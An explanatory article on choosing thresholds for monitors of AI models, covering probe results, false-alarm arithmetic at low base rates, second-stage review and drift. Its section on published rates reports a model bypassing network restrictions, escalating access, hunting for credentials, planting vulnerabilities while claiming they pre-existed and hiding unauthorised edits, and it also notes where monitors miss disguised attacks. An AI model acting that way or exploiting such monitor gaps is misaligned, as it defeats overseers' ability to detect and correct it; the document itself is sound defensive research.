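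Labeling errors also matter more when the threshold is low. People agreed with GPT-4o's labels 86.7% of the time, and with each other 77.6% of the time. Suppose 1% of the conversations in a score band are really concerning, and reviewers wrongly label 2% of the harmless ones as concerning. About 3% of the band would then appear concerning, and an operator with a 2% threshold would flag the whole band by mistake.

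### Borderline cases

The borderline-group method sets the threshold at the median score of conversations that experts judge only just worth reviewing. The experts choose these conversations without seeing the scores. Reviewers may recognise such conversations even if they can't agree on how to weigh missed cases against false alarms. If nine borderline conversations score 1.1, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4, 2.7 and 6.0, the threshold is 2.1.

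Zieky and Perie prefer the median to the mean because a case with an extreme score probably didn't belong in the group. In this example the mean would be 2.4, mostly because of the conversation that scored 6.0. However, *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards*, about an assessment of clinical skills, uses the mean.

The spread of the scores is a useful check. If the scores cluster, the experts and the monitor are probably responding to the same thing. If they are scattered over the whole range, the experts may disagree about what is borderline, may have included cases only because they were hard to judge, or may be looking at something the monitor doesn't measure.

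Shepard saw no advantage in this method over contrasting groups, because it is hard to find enough borderline cases. For rare behaviour, a worse problem is that the method does not account for how many plainly harmless conversations have the same score. If a hundred harmless conversations score around 2.1 for every borderline one, a threshold of 2.1 still flags them. A team using this method should read a random sample of what the threshold flags before adopting it.

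The methods can give similar pass marks. *Establishing a minimum passing score for the rating scale in simulation training* applied three of them to a rating scale for delivering surfactant, a lung drug. Angoff's method, borderline groups and contrasting groups gave pass marks between 63.4% and 70.6%, much closer together than the 46% and 69% from the two methods that Andrew and Hecht compared. However, the judges in the surfactant study had helped develop the rating scale, which may have made their standards more similar.

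### Strengthening the direction

Researchers can also add a direction to a model's activations, increase the amount step by step, and see at what point the model's behaviour changes.

For a linear probe, each dose corresponds to a score. Suppose the direction $w$ has length 1, and researchers add $\alpha w$ to every token's activation at the layer where the probe takes its input. Then

$$w\cdot(x_j+\alpha w) = w\cdot x_j + \alpha$$

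and the average score rises by exactly $\alpha$. The researchers sample responses at each dose and count how many show the behaviour. If the model lies in 2% of its responses up to a score of 2.5 and in 40% from a score of 3, the threshold belongs just below 3.

Shepard describes a rough equivalent in education. In 1972, James Block proposed varying the pass mark experimentally and choosing the one that led to the best results in later learning. The method gives a clear answer if results peak at some pass mark, or jump at one and then level off. In practice, results rose gradually with the pass mark, so somebody still had to decide how much later learning was enough. If higher pass marks always help a little, the best one is a perfect score, which is not a useful standard for teachers. A gradual curve also gives a monitoring team no natural place for a threshold, though this is less of a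 problem if the team knows how much harm missed detections and false alarms cause.

The intervention itself can also be misleading. Karne tried one on Qwen3Guard, a text classifier that labels requests safe or unsafe. Karne took the average difference in activations between indirect and blunt versions of the same requests, and added it while the classifier processed indirect requests that the target model had answered. The share that Qwen3Guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%, although the text didn't change. The intervention had mostly changed how blunt the requests seemed, so the increase isn't good evidence that the added direction represents harm. Half the effect remained after Karne removed the component along the classifier's own harm direction, and a direction computed entirely from harmless requests worked nearly as well.

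A dose that changes behaviour shows that the direction can cause that behaviour, but the same score in ordinary traffic may have a different origin. A score of 3 that arises naturally comes with changes in many other directions, which the experiment leaves out. Conversely, a direction might be a by-product of deception and predict it well, yet have no effect at any dose. Researchers can use dose experiments to look for a plausible range for the threshold, but they still need labelled cases to find out how often the model misbehaves at a given score without intervention.

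### The threshold for the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues built cost weights into the choice of threshold for their cyberattack probes. They chose the value that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\text{error}_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weight $w_i$ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The validation data contained no such security questions, so the weight of 2 affected only the overall error reported on test data. The threshold therefore minimised $50\cdot\text{FPR} + 5\cdot\text{FNR}$, where FNR is the share of attacks missed. Lowering the false-positive rate by one percentage point justified missing up to ten percentage points more attacks.

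It may seem odd to weight false alarms more heavily than missed cyberattacks, but the weights apply to rates, not to individual cases. The expected cost per conversation is

$$(1-\pi)\,c_{FP}\cdot\text{FPR} + \pi\,c_{FN}\cdot\text{FNR}$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate. Weights of 50 and 5 therefore imply that $(1-\pi)\,c_{FP}$ is ten times $\pi\,c_{FN}$. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, a miss is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If it is one in 100,000, a miss is about 10,000 times as bad. Kramár and colleagues give no base rate, so readers can't tell which cost ratio they had in mind.

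They trained most of their probes only on short prompts, because activations from long ones take up a lot of memory. They then tested the probes on short prompts and on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, which they made by surrounding a request with code from public repositories. The table compares some of the results with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
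|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 13.7% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 1.1% | 9.5% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 9.4% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 0.7% | 6.1% |

All the probes look usable on short prompts. On long prompts, the linear probe misses nearly every attack because it averages across tokens, and the attention probe's weighted average also dilutes most attacks. With MultiMax, a single token can instead give a harmless long prompt a high score, because each of its components, or heads, takes the highest-scoring token.

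The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. This lets a short attack dominate the average for its window and makes a single odd token less likely to trigger a flag. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

Some of the failures may come from the threshold rather than the probe. MultiMax missed no long attacks, so a higher threshold for long prompts might have removed many false alarms while missing few attacks. The attention probe flagged no ordinary long prompts, so a lower threshold might have caught more attacks without adding many false alarms. The researchers applied one threshold to both lengths, and the error rates at that threshold don't show how well another would have worked.

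The selected probe did worse on other kinds of attack, missing 26% of those that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories. Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using two thresholds. The probe alone classified cases with very low or very high scores, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified those in between, about 8% of cases. The combination had a lower error than either alone, though the error bars were wide.

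### What the weights changed

Kramár and colleagues had first weighted missed attacks at 1 instead of 5. They found the resulting miss rates extremely high and changed the weight once. For the selected design, the two weightings gave these results:

| | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 10.0% | 3.0% |
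| Multi-turn attacks missed | 39.4% | 26.3% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 69.6% | 42.5% |

Changing one weight halved the number of short attacks missed and more than tripled the false alarms on ordinary prompts. Not all of the difference comes from the threshold, because the weights also affected which of 100 trained copies of each probe the researchers kept.

The researchers changed the weight because they found the results unacceptable, not because they had estimated the harm. This is sensible, and exam panels make similar adjustments when they see how many candidates would fail. But it means that the researchers chose the weight partly by looking at the threshold it was supposed to determine.

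A weighted average can also hide an unacceptable failure. With misses weighted at 1, an attention probe that missed 92% of long attacks had the third-lowest error of the 15 monitors. A separate limit on each error rate would have excluded it. Kramár and colleagues tried hard limits on false-positive rates but found the results confusing, because a small change in a rate could make the overall score jump.

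### Few real cases

Every method based on outcomes needs concerning cases, and most teams have few real ones. Kramár and colleagues had security experts collect and label short attacks, but their multi-turn and long attacks were synthetic. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on about 8,000 examples that GPT-4o had written.

Synthetic cases can be too easy to detect. If the attacks in the concerning group are more blatant than real ones, they score higher, the two distributions cross at a higher score, and the team sets a threshold that real attacks fall below. A small number of real examples helps a probe. McKenzie and colleagues raised their average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94 by adding 32 labelled examples from the kind of data they were testing on. But 16 of those were high-stakes, and a team looking for deliberate sabotage by a model might not have that many confirmed cases.

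Small numbers also make it hard to tell how good a threshold is. If a monitor catches 16 of 20 concerning cases, its detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. The miss rate could therefore be from 6% to 44%, and the expected harm from misses varies with it by a factor of about seven.

### What the score responds to

A score can rise for reasons unrelated to the outcome. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a message as high-stakes because it mentioned going through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery. Without the word "emergency", the message was classified as low-stakes. Reassuring language lowered the score, and the probe could miss a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering".

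A feature labelled "deception" may respond when the model is only reading about deception, which is why Anthropic discarded clusters of that kind when it reviewed flagged transcripts of Mythos Preview. Contrasting groups can reveal the problem, but only if the harmless group includes texts such as crime novels, fraud-prevention guides and history essays. If it consists of recipes and coding questions, a feature that responds to the topic of deception will separate the groups almost perfectly, and the team will set a threshold that flags harmless writing about deception, including novelists' work.

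The token position where a monitor reads activations also matters. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared two positions in 15 open models to find out whether a score reflected the request itself or the model's decision to refuse it. The positions were the last token of the user's request and the last token before the reply, after the fixed formatting that marks the start of the model's turn.

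To separate these, they took pairs of models, A and B, and looked only at prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC of A's score as a predictor of A's refusals on those prompts, and $\pi_{BA}$ the same for B. Their statistic is

$$\Pi = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

If both models' scores depended only on the request, prompts that scored high for A would score equally high for B. But B answered exactly the prompts that A refused, so scores that helped predict A's refusals would hurt predictions of B's, and $\Pi$ would be 0. If each score followed its own model's decision, $\Pi$ would be positive.

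They applied this test to Latent Guard, a monitor that measures whether a prompt's activations are closer to the average harmful or the average harmless example. $\Pi$ was 0.04 at the end of the request. Just before the reply, it was 0.23, about half of $\Pi$ for the model's own probability of starting its reply with a refusal. So the same calculation on the same training examples mostly reflected the request at the first position, but reflected the model's decision to a considerable extent at the second.

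### Which outcome counts

Before labelling anything, a team has to decide whether "concerning" means that the user asked for something harmful or that the model provided it. Karne found that monitors catch fewer of the harmful requests that a model answers than of those it refuses, so this choice can reverse a team's judgment of whether a monitor works. If every harmful request counts as concerning, a monitor's score rises even when it flags requests that would have done no damage because the model refused them.

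Mishra and colleagues tested how much a monitor adds by treating the model's own refusals as a rival detector. They used 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless requests, reworded so that the harmful ones looked more innocent and the harmless ones more alarming. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, they set every monitor's threshold to flag exactly as many harmless requests as the model had refused, which makes the detection rates directly comparable:

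| Detector | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of request | 23% |
| Linear probe, end of request | 31% |
| Word-frequency classifier (text only) | 24% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier (text only) | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 (separate safety model) | 40% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |

At the end of the request, Latent Guard did worse than the model's refusals in 13 of the 15 models and better in none. The linear probe, trained on 2,000 examples of each kind, only matched the refusals, as did a classifier without access to the model's activations.

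Just before the reply, Latent Guard did better than the refusals in 12 models. But by then its score largely followed the model's decision, and directions built specifically to detect refusal caught about as many requests. Much of the improvement also came from how the researchers counted refusals. They searched each reply for phrases from a fixed list, so a refusal that used none of those phrases counted as an answer. A separate audit examined 135 replies to harmful requests that the search had counted as answers. Only 13 gave harmful help, and most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in unlisted words.

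In one exception, the researchers set the threshold using only harmless requests that sounded violent or criminal, and probes trained on 2,000 examples of each kind caught 47 to 57 percentage points more harmful requests than the refusals did. Text classifiers trained on the same examples gained almost nothing, so the activations did contain extra information. But at that threshold, the linear probe at the end of the request flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while the models refused only 4%.

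The comparison is somewhat unfair to monitors because it treats them as a replacement for refusals. An operator would use both, so a monitor that caught fewer harmful requests overall could still be valuable if it caught the ones the model answered. At the matched false-alarm rate, Latent Guard, applied just before the reply, flagged 18% of the harmful requests that counted as answered, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 19%. The added protection depends on how many of those replies were actually harmful.

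An operator who wants to know that should put only conversations with harmful replies in the concerning group. This criterion is better for a monitor meant to stop harmful replies when the model fails to refuse, but it leaves even fewer real cases. If the audited replies were a team's entire labelled sample, the team would have 13 concerning cases to set a threshold from.

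## Rare events and the number of false alarms

Concerning cases are usually scarce in live traffic too, which limits how strongly an alarm can indicate a real one. Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1950s. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. If 5% of a clinic's patients have some disorder, a psychologist who never diagnoses it is right 95% of the time, and a test has to do better than that. They found it difficult or impossible to tell whether most tests in the clinical literature met this standard.

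### How a valid test can lose to a guess

The share of all cases that a test classifies correctly is its hit rate, which Vrieze, in *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, builds up from the two groups. In the notation used here for monitors, with $\pi$ as the base rate, it is

$$\text{hit rate} = \pi\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{FPR})$$

Never raising an alarm gives a hit rate of $1-\pi$, because that policy is right about every harmless case and wrong about every concerning one. Requiring the test to beat $1-\pi$ and simplifying gives

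$$\pi\cdot\text{TPR} > (1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

The left side of the first inequality is the share of all cases that are correct alarms, and the right side is the share that are false alarms. A test is therefore better than never raising an alarm only if more than half of its alarms are correct.

Good tests can fail this requirement. *Prediction*, a chapter of an online textbook on psychological assessment, gives the example of an HIV test, using invented but plausible numbers. Of 100,000 people, 300 have HIV and 1,000 test positive, including 285 of the 300. The test therefore produces 715 false alarms and 15 misses, a total of 730 mistakes. A doctor who told everyone that they were healthy would make only 300 mistakes. The test's TPR is about 130 times its FPR, but to meet the requirement at this base rate, the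 TPR would have to be more than 332 times the FPR.

Using the test is better than telling everyone they are uninfected, because a missed infection is much worse than an unnecessary second test. A positive result also raises the probability of HIV from 0.3% to 28.5%, which is a good reason to test again. The hit rate is the right standard only when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Otherwise, the probability that justifies an alarm depends on how bad each mistake is, as in the earlier formula, and may be far below 50%.

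*Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* reports that Meehl and Rosen noticed their colleagues tended to confuse how often people with a diagnosis show a sign with how often people with the sign have the diagnosis. The HIV test is positive for 95% of people with HIV, and 28.5% of people who test positive have HIV. An operator makes the same mistake by assuming that if a monitor catches 70% of attacks, 70% of its alarms are attacks.

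### Intrusion detection

Computer security has the same problem with much rarer events. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small network that logs a million audit records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. If a detector catches every intrusive record and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are correct. If it catches only 70% of the intrusive records, 58% of its alarms are still correct. Precision in this example depends much more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate.

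A detector can raise few enough alarms for a team to review and still have very low precision. Axelsson grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so that each intrusion was one event. A team willing to review 100 false alarms a day could accept an FPR of 0.1% per event. But with only two intrusions to find, about 2% of its alarms would be correct, and Axelsson expected that by then nobody would care about the alarms. No experiments had measured how security staff react to false alarms, but studies of control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators would stop trusting a system by the time half of its alarms were false.

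Axelsson also compared two kinds of detector that roughly match the two kinds of threshold. Anomaly detectors flag whatever is unusual for a user or a computer, and signature detectors look for patterns that someone has defined in advance as attacks. Every anomaly detector in the comparison had a false-alarm rate at least ten times too high for the imagined network, while the best signature detector came close to what was needed. But only one study had tested anomaly detectors properly, and the signature detectors did much worse on attacks that were new to them, which are the main reason to look for anomalies.

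### A million conversations a day

Suppose a monitor reads a million conversations a day, and one in 100,000 is concerning. That makes ten concerning conversations, and a monitor with a TPR of 70% catches seven. The number of false alarms depends on the FPR:

| FPR | False alarms a day | Correct alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 7 | 0.07% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 7 | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 7 | 6.5% |
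| 0.001% | 10 | 7 | 41% |
| 0.0007% | 7 | 7 | 50% |

If each review takes ten minutes, the alarms at a 1% false positive rate would occupy more than 200 full-time reviewers, and those at 0.1% about 21. The table keeps the TPR at 70% throughout, which is optimistic because in practice a higher threshold would also lose some of the seven correct alarms.

For half of the alarms to be correct, the FPR has to be about 0.0007%, or one false alarm in 143,000 harmless conversations. That is a thousandth of the rate at which the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged ordinary short prompts. Such a low rate is also very hard to verify. By the earlier sample-size formula, an operator would need about 428,000 independent harmless conversations to be 95% confident of meeting it, and would have to set the threshold at the highest score among them. At this base rate, a sample of live traffic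 that large would contain about four concerning conversations. If one of them had the highest score, the threshold would be too high, so someone would have to read the highest-scoring conversations before setting the threshold.

The absence of a flag is also less informative than it looks. Only about 3 of the 990,000 unflagged conversations are concerning, so an unflagged conversation has a 99.9997% chance of being harmless. Without any monitor, a conversation would still have a 99.999% chance of being harmless.

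### Published rates of misbehaviour

One in 100,000 is an assumption, but Anthropic has published some real rates for Mythos Preview. Two come from automated reviews of its training. One is for episodes in which the model got around network restrictions to download data that let it shortcut the task. The other is for episodes in which it escalated its access when blocked, for example by reaching a command line from an interface meant to offer only a graphical screen.

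The other rates come from monitoring the model's use inside the company and mostly concern earlier versions. When the model lacked credentials for a service, it sometimes searched for them. When asked to find vulnerabilities in software, it occasionally inserted some and claimed they were already there. After finding a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, it once kept the changes out of the project's history.

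The table applies a monitor with a TPR of 70% to each rate. A completion is one response from the model.

| Behaviour | Reported rate | Precision at 1% FPR | FPR at which half of alarms are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating access, in training | 0.2% of episodes | 12% | 0.14% |
| Trying to bypass network restrictions, in training | 0.05% of episodes | 3.4% | 0.035% |
| Circumventing restrictions, in use | Under 0.01% of completions | Under 0.7% | Under 0.007% |
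| Clear dishonesty, in use | Under 0.0002% of completions | Under 0.014% | Under 0.00014% |
| Covering up wrongdoing, in use | Under one in a million transcripts | Under 0.007% | Under 0.00007% |

The assumed rate of one in 100,000 isn't extreme, since it falls between the limits for circumventing restrictions and for clear dishonesty. A monitor with a 1% false positive rate might be tolerable for finding access escalation during training, but for cover-ups it would produce more than 14,000 false alarms for each correct one.

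These rates count only the cases that an automated process found. If it found half of them, the true rates are twice as high. The 0.2% figure may instead be too high, because it is the share of episodes that a summarising tool flagged, and some of those flags may be wrong. The rates for use inside the company cover only one developer's staff, and Anthropic warns that cover-ups could be more common where the possibility of one is more salient. These figures also don't measure how often users ask for harmful help.

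Rarity also makes such behaviour hard to find by testing. A team needs about 30,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a behaviour that occurs in one transcript in 10,000, and about three million if it occurs in one in a million. Before giving staff wide access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic spent 24 hours testing an early version for misalignment. The most concerning behaviours appeared only later, during monitored use. Anthropic says this is partly because many of the worst behaviours are rare and its automated tests cannot easily imitate very long sessions.

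### More chances to raise an alarm

The reported rates have different units, which matters for false alarms as well as for misbehaviour. A monitor that scores every completion has many chances to flag a long transcript by mistake. If a harmless task gives the monitor $n$ independent opportunities to raise an alarm, each with a false-positive rate of $p$, the probability of no false alarm is $(1-p)^n$. The false-positive rate for the whole task is therefore

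$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Gao calculates how quickly a rate of 5% grows:

| Opportunities | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks flagged | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

A developer who tests the monitor on single completions would measure a 5% false-alarm rate, and more test data of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise. An operator who pays for a review whenever a twenty-step task raises an alarm would pay to review nearly two-thirds of harmless tasks.

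Steps in the same task are rarely independent, because they share a topic, a user and often much of their text. Without knowing how they are related, Gao can only give bounds:

$$p \;\le\; \text{task FPR} \;\le\; \min(1,\, np)$$

The lower bound applies if every task with a false alarm has $n$ of them, and the upper bound applies if no task has more than one. For ten opportunities at 5%, the task's rate could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, so the 40.1% figure for independent steps is not the worst case. The operator can avoid guessing by measuring false alarms per task, using each task's highest score as Gao does.

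False positives accumulate quickly when a monitor scores every token and uses the maximum as the conversation's score. If token scores in a 2,000-token conversation were independent, keeping the conversation's false-positive rate at 1% would require a per-token rate of about 0.0005%. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the per-token rate could probably be somewhat higher. But a threshold at the 99th percentile of tokens would still flag most long conversations unless high scores were concentrated in a few of them.

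The chance of detection also grows with the number of steps, but only steps where something is wrong count. If a model misbehaves in ten steps of a task, a monitor that catches 20% of bad steps has an 89% chance of catching at least one, provided its misses are independent. But if the model's only bad step is deleting a file in the last of 20 steps, the monitor has a 20% chance of catching it, and each of the 19 earlier steps could raise a false alarm.

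### Many features at once

False alarms accumulate across features in the same way. Suppose a team monitors 50 independent features, each with a threshold at its 99th percentile on harmless transcripts. At least one feature will flag $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 39%, of harmless transcripts. If the features aren't independent, the share can be anything from 1% to 50%. The pipeline for Mythos Preview also flagged transcripts feature by feature, so the share of transcripts it flagged could have been well above 1%.

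Neuropsychologists know this effect from testing memory, attention and other abilities. Healthy people who take many tests usually get some scores that would look abnormal on their own. If a clinician gave 20 independent tests and called the lowest 5% of scores on each one abnormal, 64% of healthy people would have at least one abnormal score, as in Gao's table. In practice, people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and this correlation usually lowers the figure. Clinicians need to know how many low scores are normal for a healthy person who takes the same set of tests.

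A monitoring team could flag a transcript only if several features exceed their thresholds. With 50 independent features, about 1.4% of harmless transcripts would have three or more above the 99th percentile. This rule would miss a transcript in which only one feature is extremely active. Correlated features would also weaken the rule. For example, three features that all respond to crime fiction could flag the same harmless story, and the team would be counting the same evidence three times.

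Another option is to set a stricter threshold for each feature. Dividing the permitted 1% false-alarm rate among 50 features allows each 0.02%, and the upper bound guarantees that the total stays within 1% however the features are related. But verifying a limit of 0.02% takes about 15,000 independent harmless transcripts, compared with 299 for a limit of 1%.

Treating the whole set of features as one monitor is usually more efficient. The team uses one sample of harmless transcripts to convert each feature's activation into a percentile, then scores each transcript by the highest percentile any feature reaches. It uses a second sample to set a single threshold on that score. The second sample already reflects any correlations between features, so the team doesn't have to estimate them. This approach loses some sensitivity, because adding features that never detect anything raises the shared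 threshold for the useful ones.

### A second stage of review

Most operators can't reduce the false-positive rate of one monitor to 0.0007%, but they can check its alarms with a more resource-intensive method. In the HIV example, the probability of HIV after one positive result is 28.5%. That becomes the base rate for a second test. According to *Prediction*, a second positive result raises the probability to 98.1% if the two tests' errors are independent.

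Each independent stage multiplies the odds that a case is concerning by its TPR divided by its FPR. For the monitor with a 1% FPR, the odds start at 1 to 99,999, and the first stage multiplies them by 70. A second stage that catches 90% of concerning conversations and flags 1% of harmless ones multiplies them by another 90. On an average day, the second stage reduces the 7 correct alarms to 6.3 and the 10,000 false alarms to 100, which raises precision from 0.07% to 5.9%. It reads only about 1% of the traffic, so it can be a large model or a person.

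The figure of 1% assumes that harmless conversations that fooled the first stage are no more likely than others to fool the second. That is often false. If a probe reacts to the word "emergency" and a text classifier does too, the classifier will confirm many of the probe's mistakes. The relevant rate is therefore the share of the first stage's false alarms that the second stage also flags, and precision depends heavily on it:

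| First-stage false alarms that the second stage also flags | False alarms left | Correct alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 6.3 | 39% |
| 1% | 100 | 6.3 | 5.9% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 6.3 | 0.6% |
| 60% | 6,000 | 6.3 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 6.3 | 0.07% |

In the last row, the second stage keeps 90% of the correct alarms and 90% of the false ones, so precision is the same as if the operator had discarded a tenth of the alarms at random. A second stage improves precision only if it keeps a larger share of the correct alarms than of the false ones. Similarly, repeating an HIV test that always makes the same mistake on the same blood would leave the probability of infection at 28.5%, however many times the result came back positive.

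A second-stage classifier with an FPR of 1% on all harmless traffic could produce any row of the table, because the first stage's false alarms make up only 1% of that traffic. An operator therefore has to measure the second stage's errors on conversations that the first stage has flagged. The two stages' errors are more likely to be independent if the stages use different evidence. For an agent flagged for tampering with files, the second stage might check the logs to see which files changed instead of looking for suspicious wording again.

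Correlated misses do less harm in this arrangement. If the two stages miss concerning conversations independently, together they catch 63% of them. If the first stage already misses every concerning conversation that the second would miss, together they catch the full 70%. No second stage can recover the three concerning conversations a day that the first stage misses.

A large number of false alarms can cause human reviewers to miss real cases. At a precision of 0.07%, a reviewer reads about 1,400 alarms for each correct one, and after dismissing a thousand in a row may dismiss the next without reading it carefully. Axelsson mentions old advice to burglars to work during normal hours, when staff are used to false alarms. A team can check for this problem by adding conversations it knows are concerning to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

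### Estimating the base rate from the alarms

All of these calculations need a base rate, and an operator might hope to get it from the monitor. The share of live traffic that the monitor flags, $f$, is the sum of correct and false alarms, as in the earlier equation for a baseline that contains concerning cases. Solving that equation for the base rate gives

$$\pi = \frac{f-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

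For example, if a monitor with a TPR of 71% and an FPR of 1% flags 1.3% of conversations, the estimated base rate is 0.3/70, or 0.43%. But if the FPR on this traffic is 1.3%, the estimate is zero, and every alarm is false. If the FPR is higher still, the estimate is negative, which is impossible, so either at least one of the inputs is wrong or chance has lowered the flag rate.

The estimate depends on a small difference between two numbers, so a small error in either changes it a lot. Suppose the operator measured the false-positive rate of 1% on 10,000 independent harmless conversations. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%, which moves the estimated base rate from 0.71% down to 0.14%. That range covers only sampling error. Karne's thresholds produced at least twice the intended false-positive rate on a second collection of real conversations, an error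 larger than the difference the estimate depends on.

The method fails for very rare behaviour. With a million conversations a day, a base rate of one in 100,000 and an FPR of 1%, the monitor produces seven correct alarms among 10,000 false ones. The number of false alarms would typically vary by about 100 from day to day by chance alone, so an operator watching the total could not tell whether it included the seven correct alarms.

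Reading some of the alarms is a much better way to find out. In the example with a flag rate of 1.3%, about 23% of the alarms are correct if the FPR is 1%, and none are if it is 1.3%. In a random sample of 200 alarms, reviewers would find about 47 concerning conversations in the one case and none in the other. If $q$ is the share of alarms that they confirm, the base rate is

$$\pi = \frac{f\cdot q}{\text{TPR}}$$

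This version doesn't require the FPR, but the estimated base rate is inversely proportional to the TPR. If the monitor catches 35.5% of real cases instead of the 71% it caught in testing, the base rate is 0.86% instead of 0.43%. To check the TPR, a team has to find concerning conversations that the monitor missed, for example by reading a random sample of those it didn't flag. At a base rate of 0.43% and a TPR of 71%, about one in 800 of the sampled conversations would be concerning. At a base rate of one in 100,000 and a TPR of 70%, about one in 330,000 would be, so the team would have to rely on cases it had created itself.

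## When the traffic or the model changes

Operators compute a threshold from past cases and apply it to new ones, so the threshold can be wrong if the new cases differ from the past ones. Harmless traffic can change, such as when a company starts offering its model in more countries. Concerning cases can change when people invent new attacks, misbehaviour becomes rarer or a new policy redefines what counts as concerning. The developer can also update the model, so the same text produces different activations and a different score.

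To see these effects separately, suppose that scores follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for harmless conversations, and a mean of 3 and the same spread for concerning ones, which make up 1% of traffic. The operator sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of harmless scores, 2.33, and leaves it there. Each row of the table changes one thing:

| Change | FPR | TPR | Precision |
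|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 43% |
| Harmless scores rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 75% | 18% |
| Harmless scores rise by 1 | 9.2% | 75% | 8% |
| Concerning scores fall by 1 | 1.0% | 37% | 27% |
| Concerning cases become ten times rarer | 1.0% | 75% | 7% |
| An update raises every score by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 9% |
| An update lowers every score by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 90% |

A norm-referenced threshold no longer flags the intended share of harmless conversations when their scores shift, whether because the traffic or the model changed. Its justification doesn't depend on the scores of concerning conversations. If those scores fall by 1, the monitor still flags 1% of harmless conversations, as intended, but it catches only half as many concerning ones, and an operator who checks only the false-positive rate would not notice.

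An absolute threshold is more affected by these changes. If the operator chose 2.33 because 43% of alarms were correct, every change in the table makes that figure wrong, though some other changes, such as extra small talk that scores far below the threshold, would not. The last row is the most misleading because the monitor seems to have improved, with 90% of alarms now correct, but it misses 63% of concerning conversations. Neither update affects AUROC, which stays at 0.983 because every score moves by the same amount.

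When harmless scores rise, the false-positive rate grows by a larger factor at stricter thresholds. A rise of 0.5 multiplies the rate by 2.5 if the target was 5%, by 3.4 if it was 1%, and by 4.8 if it was 0.1%. Monitors for rare behaviour need the strictest thresholds, so small changes in traffic affect them most.

### Moving a threshold between domains

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested how a threshold performs when the subject matter changes. They built probes for rule violations in 20 domains, including European data protection law, US health privacy law and the content policies of companies such as Google and Reddit. Each probe's direction was the difference between a model's average activations on compliant and violating texts. They fitted a direction and a threshold in each domain and applied both to the other 19, giving 380 ordered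 pairs of domains.

The directions transferred well. AUROC averaged 0.943 in other domains, compared with 0.952 in the original one, and was at least 0.79 for every pair of domains. The thresholds were much less reliable. A threshold set to flag 5% of compliant cases flagged a median of 7% in other domains and 26% to 31% at the 95th percentile of domain pairs. Chance accounts for some of this, because no domain had more than 100 compliant test cases and one had only 16. But with 100 cases to set a threshold and 100 to test it, chance alone would rarely raise the rate from 5% to more than about 12%.

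Absolute readings also transferred badly. Sadhu and colleagues converted the scores into probabilities and measured the calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted probability and the share of cases that really were violations. The error rose from 0.023 within a domain to 0.156 across domains. With an error that large, a predicted probability of 50% could mean that 35% or 65% of such cases were violations. An operator who flagged everything above a chosen probability would therefore apply a different standard in each domain without knowing it.

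Average accuracy barely reflects this. With the threshold set halfway between the average compliant and violating scores, accuracy fell only from 90% to 88% across domains. In the worst cases it fell to 56%, where guessing would get about 50%.

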